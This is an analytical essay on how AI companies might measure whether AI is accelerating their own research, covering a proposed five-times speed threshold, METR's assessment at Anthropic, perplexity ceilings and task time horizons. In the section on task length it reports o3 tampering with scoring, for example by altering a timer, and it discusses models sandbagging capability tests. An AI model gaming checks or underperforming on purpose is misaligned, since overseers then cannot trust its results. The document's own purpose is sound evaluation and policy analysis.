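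Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart in Anthropic's system card, so small errors are likely. If each score were off by up to one point in either direction, the ratio would lie between about 2.1 and 3.4. Errors of this size would therefore not change the conclusion that Mythos Preview stayed below five times the trend.

### How reliable are the trend and the index?

The trend in the Mythos calculation depends on only two models, although Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a line to all of a company's scores over a longer period. With two models, an unusually strong or weak release at either end changes the normal speed, and therefore the threshold. Mythos Preview would have reached a ratio of five if the normal speed had been 8.7 points a year, about half the value Anterola and colleagues used. They note that if progress has accelerated, the 2024 trend will be steeper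 than the trend for 2018 to 2024. A company that prefers a high threshold therefore has a reason to choose 2024. For a common rule, somebody other than the company should choose the period.

The scores also come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's. Anthropic warned that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The ratio of 2.66 is still meaningful, because both speeds come from the same chart. But the calculation cannot be used to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, and outsiders cannot reproduce it without knowing which benchmarks Anthropic included. Anterola and colleagues reply that the slope of the index depends little on the choice of benchmarks, citing tests by Ho and co-authors, who described the index in 2025. They accept that someone will have to repeat those tests as Epoch adds new benchmarks.

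They also argue that a benchmark can miss important parts of real-world performance and still show how fast models improve. This works as long as the missing abilities improve at a similar pace. If a company trained its models heavily for the kinds of task in the index, its measured rate of progress could rise even if its models became no more useful for research. A model could also become much better at running long experiments while an index made up mostly of short tests hardly changed.

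The factor of five also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. Anterola and colleagues say that the index has risen in a remarkably straight line. This makes the assumption convenient but doesn't prove it. For a score that grows exponentially, they would compare logarithms instead. Doing this with the Mythos scores would lower the ratio from 2.66 to about 2.3.

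Test conditions can also change the result, because a model's score depends on the software around it and on how much computing power it may use to answer. Anterola and colleagues reply that if better conditions mainly help newer models, ordinary tests underestimate those models, so a company whose measured progress crosses the threshold has really crossed it. But this holds only if testers use the same conditions for the older and newer models. If they give the newer model ten times the computing power, some of the measured progress will come from the extra computing power.

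Measuring each company separately can also cause false alarms. A company that is 25 points behind its competitors might catch up in a single release by copying methods they have published. If it did so within three months, it could cross the threshold even though it had not automated any research and the most advanced AI in the world had not improved. A company founded in 2025 would also have no trend for 2024. Anterola and colleagues mention an industry-wide trend as an alternative, which would give new companies a baseline. To avoid the false alarm, analysts would also have to check whether the new model was better than the most advanced AI before it.

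#### Perplexity as an alternative

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare a different measure, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity combined with other evaluations the most promising basis for shared thresholds.

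According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, models began to solve long-standing open mathematics problems.

Perplexity has advantages over an index of benchmarks because it does not run out of hard questions in the same way, and a company can measure it on the base model, before the later training that turns that model into a finished product. But Hindustan Times points out that companies train on different data and divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity may also miss gains in reasoning from the later training. And if the sample is OpenAI's private code, outsiders cannot run the test.

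Pachocki proposes a limit on how capable models may become before companies meet a safety milestone, not on how fast they improve. Analysts could still calculate a speed from perplexity scores, but they would have to decide how much progress a hundredth of a point represents. Perplexity also cannot keep falling at a constant rate, because some of any text is unpredictable. A fixed past trend would therefore become harder to match, and a company could speed up its research without this showing in the ratio.

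### A late signal that companies can delay

The five-times rule measures progress that has already happened. A company builds its newest model with help from older ones, so the rise in the newest model's score does not include any research that model will speed up. Anterola and colleagues recognise this delay and expect progress to be faster still once the new model is used in research. They consider the delay acceptable because it makes the threshold conservative, and therefore a minimum that every company should be willing to accept.

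"Conservative" here means slow to trigger, whereas a cautious regulator would want an early warning. By the time a company crosses the threshold, it has made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months. If it continues at that speed during the six weeks it might take to run the tests and agree on a response, it will gain another seven months of normal progress. The rule could confirm a dramatic acceleration but would leave little time to prepare for it. A threshold based on what AI systems can do in research might give earlier warning.

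The rule can also miss an acceleration that meets its own definition, because it averages over the whole time between two releases. Suppose a company releases a model nine months after its last one. It progressed at normal speed for the first six months and at five times normal speed for the final three. It made 21 months' worth of normal progress in nine months, so the measured ratio is 2.3 instead of five.

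Companies could exploit this by delaying a release. If a company gains 21 points in three months, its speed is 84 points a year and it crosses the threshold. If it waits another month before releasing the same model, the speed falls to 63 points a year and the ratio to 3.9. The company can still use the model for its own research during that month. A company might also delay a release for good reasons, such as building better safeguards, and its measured speed would fall just as much.

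Anterola and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote. They would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but companies do not always publish it. They suggest that external auditors may have to measure capability if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold. This would solve most of the problem, but the rule would lose much of its appeal because it would no longer depend only on public information.

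The dates used affect the ratio even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose Mythos Preview had been ready for internal use six weeks before its announcement, while Opus 4.5 had been ready only on its release date. The gap between them would have been 92 days instead of 134, and the ratio 3.9 instead of 2.66.

Other limits on speed don't require this measurement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the next model's capabilities. According to the article, Anthropic's chief executive also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can develop its own successor without human involvement.

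### Acting on a speed-up whatever its cause

All three companies require some link between AI and the speed-up. Anterola and colleagues include this link when they state their threshold, but their calculation uses only scores and dates, so a company might cross the threshold simply because it bought far more chips.

They suggest checking whether models are also improving much faster on benchmarks for AI research, and whether the company suddenly started using more computing power for training or experiments. The results could make one explanation more likely, but showing the cause is difficult and requires data that companies rarely publish.

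They also argue that a company should respond to a large speed-up even if nobody can identify the cause, because it leaves defenders less time to adapt. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable software is in the same position whether a new hacking tool came from automated research or from a larger data centre. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

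This is a strong argument for responding to speed, but the right response still depends on the cause. If AI agents are doing the research, the company needs to supervise them closely and check their work. If the speed-up comes from a single large purchase of chips, closer supervision of agents would do little about it, and progress may slow again when the company stops expanding. Automation could also create a feedback loop, and Anthropic's April wording includes the question of whether the trend could lead to "even greater acceleration". A company could respond to any large speed-up by testing its models more often and giving defenders more time before each release, and keep the strictest measures for cases where automation is a plausible cause.

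## Has AI progress sped up, and can the cause be shown?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as they used to, and AI is probably one of the reasons. On public scores, none of the three companies is improving at close to five times its 2024 rate. But the estimated speedup depends heavily on the baseline, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence about the cause, which outsiders cannot check.

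### The newest public scores

Epoch AI has published index scores for models released up to August 2026. The table applies the five-times rule to these scores by comparing each company's best model with its best from at least three months earlier. The baseline is the rise from a model released in the first half of 2024 to the same company's best at the end of that year. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, too late for that data set, so its score of 167 comes from a separate Epoch page.

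| Company | Recent gain | Points a year | 2024 baseline | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) to GPT-6 Astra (167) | 14.5 | GPT-4o to o1 | 23.2 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 22.1 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6) to Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1) | 5.2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.8 | 0.4 |

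On these figures OpenAI is progressing more slowly than in 2024. That is mostly a fact about 2024, when OpenAI released o1. This was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and such models scored far higher than their predecessors. If the baseline starts earlier or stops before o1, the verdict on GPT-6 Astra changes completely:

| Baseline for OpenAI | Points a year | Ratio for Astra | Score Astra needed to cross |
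|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (May to December 2024) | 23.2 | 0.6 | 204 |
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 9.3 | 1.6 | 179 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 2.2 | 6.5 | 166 |

Astra crosses the threshold with the last baseline. Neither period that Anterola and colleagues propose would allow that baseline, since both run to the end of 2024 and so include o1. But someone could defend it as a measure of how fast OpenAI progressed before reasoning models.

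Epoch's scores also have measurement error. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 159 to 165, which is wider than the gain from that model to Astra.

For the industry as a whole, Epoch fits two straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. The record rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Extending the second line to early September 2026 gives a predicted score of about 165 for the next record, with a range of 162 to 171. Astra's score of 167 is well within that range. By this measure, progress more than doubled in speed two years ago and has been steady since.

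An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated its size at 90 per cent. Epoch AI noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. AI systems led hardly any research at the time. So the best-documented acceleration in the public data probably came from a new way of training models, and anyone who attributes a later acceleration to automation has to rule out a similar change in training.

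### How Anthropic measures its own speed

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether the trend in its own version of the index had changed slope. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests. According to the notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

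Anthropic then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it. The slope ratio is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the chosen date as before it.

Anyone can run a crude version of this test with Epoch's public scores. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 12.9 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, the ratio falls to 1.4. A fitted line would be less sensitive to a single model, but the second period contains few models.

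Anthropic's estimates have risen during the autumn. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company found no sustained doubling due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

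### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most thorough outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

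METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised it.

The estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Public scores alone would therefore have given an out-of-date picture, as the five-times rule does when it relies on release dates.

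The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its choices in the analysis, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the result was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up comes from that error rather than from faster progress.

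METR also warned that the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. That explanation fits poorly with Epoch's data, in which the industry's record rose much faster after September 2024 than before. Anthropic's recent rate of 22 points a year is about three and a half times the 6 points a year of the models without reasoning.

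Despite these doubts, there is good evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic. METR's whole range of results lies above 1, and the crude calculation from public scores also suggests some acceleration. However, the evidence for any particular figure is weak, and none of the estimates supports a factor of five.

### Has Anthropic doubled its speed?

A figure of 1.9 is awkward for Anthropic, whose threshold was a doubling. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up progress considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private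 report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

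When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that the company could not say this with confidence only days after METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written that, on her reading of the estimate and Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed the threshold.

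Part of the disagreement may arise because people compare the present rate of progress with different baselines. METR's factor of 1.9 is relative to the past rate. Anthropic's wording of April 2026, which the company replaced in July, compared the present rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI. METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate. The present rate is about 1.6 times that, which is well short of a doubling. If AI's share were also 80 per cent at Anthropic, the company would have to progress at about 2.7 times its old rate before AI had doubled its speed.

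This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, but Anthropic's engineers already used Claude in 2024 and 2025, so the rate without AI would be lower than 1.18 and the effect of AI larger. METR's upper figure of 3 would also count as a doubling under the April wording. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI has doubled Anthropic's speed, and the difference between 1.9 and 2 is much too small to decide it.

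### How much of the research AI does

Companies also publish figures on AI's share of the work, which are easier to produce than estimates of speed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

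In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

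Anthropic's figure is a share of all research work, while OpenAI's describes the longest kind of task its system can handle. Neither announcement includes a comparison with research done without AI, and each company assessed itself.

Other figures are more dramatic but less informative. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

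METR had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied on a staff survey. In its review that May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

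AI's share of the work can be a misleading measure, as an independent test shows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Measured by work done, AI's share was close to 100 per cent, yet it produced no research that the specialists accepted. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better.

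### Why a large share need not mean faster progress

Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people's time, so saving time helps only up to a point. Economists describe such a process with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A simple one for research is:

pace of research = L^a × C^(1 − a)

L is the amount of research labour and C is the computing power for experiments, both relative to a starting level of 1. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the pace depends on labour. If L and C both double, the pace doubles. If only L doubles and a is 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of 1.4.

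Suppose that AI takes over a share s of the work and that people spend the time they save on what is left. They can then get through 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much work as before. The table gives the resulting pace for two assumed exponents, with computing power unchanged:

| Share of work done by AI | Effective labour | Pace if a = 0.5 | Pace if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
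| 80% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 96% | 25 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 4.0 |

With an exponent of 0.5, AI would have to do 75 per cent of the work to double the pace of research, and 96 per cent to make it five times as fast. A company could therefore hand over most of its research to AI and still be far from the five-times threshold. The last few per cent matter most in this model because people spend all their time on the work AI cannot do. Raising AI's share from 96 to 99 per cent doubles the pace again.

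The formula also makes the staff polls less surprising. Even if AI made everyone 12 times as productive, the pace would rise by a factor of only 3.5 with an exponent of 0.5, or 2.1 with an exponent of 0.3. The second figure is close to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, but that is no reason to believe the exponent is 0.3, because the 12 is very unreliable and new models' scores also depend on the computing power used to train them.

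The main dispute is whether labour can replace computing power. The formula allows this without limit, so a large enough workforce can reach any pace with the same chips. But an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week will occupy them for that week however fast an agent writes the code. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of computing power and the chips were already busy, extra labour would not speed up research. However, better researchers choose more informative experiments, and AI can rewrite software so that the same chips do more. Both would speed up research even if AI did only a modest share of the work.

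METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion.

Research can also speed up a lot when AI leads only a small share of it. METR's interviews suggested that research at Anthropic advances mainly because people use AI as an assistant, and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. An engineer who finishes a job in half the time with Claude's help still leads that job, so it would not count towards the 26 per cent. This may explain how Anthropic could roughly double its speed while Claude led only about a quarter of the work. Applied to that quarter alone, the formula gives a speed-up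 of at most 16 per cent at the exponents in the table.

Sceptics can point to results outside the benchmarks. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's models showed flat scores on real research tasks in 2026, while their index scores kept rising. If he is right, a rising index score does not necessarily mean that models are gaining the ability that would make research speed itself up.

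### What would separate automation from other causes

METR was confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute faster than before, which ruled out one rival explanation for the company's acceleration. It also believed that factors other than AI had influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. The 80 per cent figure is METR's guess for October 2026.

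Several other explanations need different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More computing power for experiments | Experiment budgets grew faster just before the scores did |
| More or better staff | Progress per researcher stayed the same |
| A new method that people discovered | Records trace the gain to one idea, and other companies speed up when they copy it |
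| Training aimed at the benchmarks | Scores rise on the index but not on new tests or in real work |
| Automation | Progress rises for the same staff and computing power, most of all in the projects that use AI most |

The last row is hard to establish because the teams that use AI most may also have the easiest problems or the most computing power. To address this, a company could assign similar research projects at random, let half of the teams use the newest model and restrict the others to an older one, and compare how much each project improved the next model. This experiment would slow the company's progress somewhat, and it would miss benefits that spread between teams, such as a software tool that everyone uses. But it would measure the effect of AI directly, which a trend line or a poll can't do.

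Timing could also help identify the cause. If automation is responsible, progress should speed up each time staff start using a better internal model. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for automated AI research, which should give it a clear starting date for each one. But with only a handful of models, such a pattern could easily arise by chance.

Most of these checks require internal records, so outsiders cannot carry them out. METR saw many of these records, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

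Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That risk is real for the details of a new training method, but it is a weaker reason to withhold broad figures, such as how quickly staff and experiment budgets have grown. Those figures would let outsiders test at least two of the rival explanations. McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stands against its policy.

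## Could a threshold for automated research give earlier warning?

A threshold on the speed of progress can only confirm an acceleration that has already begun. A company could instead test whether AI can do research, measure the length of the tasks it completes, estimate how much it speeds up researchers, or set a ceiling on capability. Some of these measures would probably have given an earlier warning at Anthropic, but all of them leave it unclear exactly when a model has crossed the threshold. A ceiling also requires someone to decide how much capability is too much.

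### Tests of research ability

Anthropic has tried several versions of this approach. Under its first policy, it checked whether models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it created a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. A company can test for this ability before its staff have used the model for research, and therefore before the model has affected the speed of progress.

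The entry-level threshold soon became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had raised the same problem with Opus 4.5 the previous November, and had therefore promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

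As long as a model fails simple research exercises, a company can be confident that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Once the model passes them, the company has to judge whether it could also handle the vague instructions and failed experiments of a real job.

Later in February, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with the one about doubling the speed of progress. The new threshold is still subjective, because people disagree about whether Anthropic has doubled its speed. Anthropic also lost an earlier warning. METR's estimate of a near-doubling compares progress before and after October 2025, and Anthropic was already struggling to rule out the entry-level threshold that November. If Anthropic had treated this doubt as crossing the threshold, as it does for biological weapons, it would have acted about a year before METR published its estimate.

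However, the threshold could have come too late if Anthropic had waited for clear proof. METR found that people at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company may therefore double its speed before AI can fully replace even a junior researcher.

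A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach this level without replacing anyone. OpenAI treats it as an early milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level.

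A model should reach the High threshold well before it speeds up research fivefold. If one assistant for each researcher doubles research labour, then under the production function used earlier, research would go 1.4 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5, or 1.2 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3. But the definition of High includes no test or score, and OpenAI would have to estimate what its researchers could have done with 2024 tools.

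The first models that OpenAI assessed under this definition, o3 and o4-mini in 2025, did not reach High. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a research intern doesn't by itself show whether the company has now reached it. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and people often had to intervene when OpenAI's intern worked on longer tasks. But High depends on the total effect on OpenAI's research, and several interns working through the night might help a researcher as much as one good engineer.

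OpenAI's leading indicator for the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, would probably appear much later. It may come before a fivefold speed-up, but models that mostly assisted people were enough to roughly double Anthropic's speed. OpenAI also doesn't define "superhuman". Google DeepMind's highest research threshold is for AI that can do the work of any of its research teams at similar cost, and someone can at least check the cost.

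Any of these tests would give a late warning if a model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR noticed no sandbagging when it tested o3, but warned that the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it. If a model is able and inclined to sandbag, OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

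A company can also build in a safety margin, so that its tests trigger while models are still well below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It could not confidently predict what a model at six times the scale would do, so it relied on rough predictions.

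### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Some critics of OpenAI's Critical level want companies to halt when this horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference without AI. Two months is a somewhat arbitrary choice, but a company would know in advance what it had committed to, and an outside organisation could run the test.

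Unfortunately, the result can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, the time left before the limit would be:

| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings needed to reach 350 hours | Time left |
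|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 5.0 | About 20 months |
| 71 hours | 2.3 | About 9 months |
| More than 270 hours | Less than 0.4 | Less than 2 months |

A developer could use this model's results to argue either that it had plenty of time or that it should already be preparing to halt.

Models were already cheating in 2025, when their horizons were much shorter. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's tests, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half and tried to cheat in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. But when it had to make code run faster on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that the code seemed implausibly fast. METR counted successful cheats as failures.

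That rule makes sense for measuring useful work, because a faked result is worthless to a company. It is less cautious as a safety rule, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Either way, a company should choose its rule before it sees the results.

Long tasks are also expensive to create, and METR would need many new ones for a two-month limit. Timing three people on each of ten two-month tasks would take five years of skilled work. The models might improve considerably before the testers finished.

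A long horizon also wouldn't prove that a model can do good research, as the rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' test suggest. A model could exceed the two-month limit on engineering tasks that are easy to grade and still have poor research ideas. Halting at that point might be premature, although better engineering alone could speed up a company's research.

### Faster researchers

Some researchers describe AI systems by how much they speed up research labour. A system has a labour speed-up of three if it helps a company build better models as much as tripling the speed at which all its employees work. Under this definition, the company can spend as much on running AI as on salaries, and its staff have perhaps six months to learn to use the system. Systems near the top of the scale outperform the best human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely, and systems beyond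 that level are greatly superhuman.

Research as a whole speeds up less than labour does. With computing power unchanged, the same production function gives these figures:

| Labour speed-up | Pace of research if the exponent is 0.5 | Pace of research if the exponent is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 214 | 14.6 | 5.0 |

A threshold at a threefold labour speed-up would therefore trigger long before research became five times as fast. It could also warn of a loss of human oversight that a speed threshold would miss.

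But labour speed-up is a weaker guide to how quickly new dangers will arrive, and it is difficult to measure. Staff polls like Anthropic's are weak evidence. An analyst can instead infer it from the speed of progress. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing at roughly 1.6 times the rate it would without AI. In the production function, that would require a labour speed-up of about 2.6 with an exponent of 0.5, or 4.8 with an exponent of 0.3.

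These calculations are crude and don't settle whether Anthropic has reached a labour speed-up of three, but all of them put it above two. OpenAI's High level would require a speed-up of about two if having an assistant doubles a researcher's output. In that case, Anthropic may already have passed a threshold like High, although nobody has shown that it is close to a fivefold speed-up.

A company could also act on forecasts, but experts did not foresee the recent acceleration well. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration either. A company that relied on those forecasts would have seen little reason to prepare quickly.

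### Ceilings on capability

A ceiling is a level of capability that companies agree not to exceed until they have met a safety condition. Unlike a speed threshold, it applies however slowly a company approaches it. If companies set a ceiling of 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the best model scored 167, the industry would reach it in about 20 months at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or in four months at five times that pace. The ceiling would stop companies in both cases, whereas the five-times rule would never affect the slower one.

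Companies would not need to show what caused their progress. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. A ceiling would apply to those gains whether or not this explanation is right.

#### OpenAI's proposal

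On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as saying that companies should not cross these limits until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. Free Press Journal gives one example of such a milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

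On 30 November, OpenAI added that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and that these limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date, so the most important detail is missing.

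The measure is simple to calculate. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in the text

Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37 per cent. GPT-4's score of 0.91 corresponds to about 40 per cent, and a score of 0.76, the level at which the mathematical breakthroughs began, corresponds to about 47 per cent.

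A perplexity ceiling could work very early, because a company can track perplexity while training a model and could stop before anyone had used the model for research. A company couldn't do this with an index based on released models.

But nobody knows where the limit should be. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent. According to Free Press Journal, he said that OpenAI does not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Companies could set the limit just above 0.70 as a precaution, but a dangerous ability might appear before a model reaches that score or much later.

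A perplexity ceiling can also miss large improvements. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other later training. A ceiling just below GPT-4's score might have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2 without stopping. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect this kind of progress.

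#### Comparing scores between companies

Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Whether a ceiling stops a company could depend on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, and the sum of −ln(p) is 200 for both. If one company divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00. A ceiling at 0.90 would stop only the first company.

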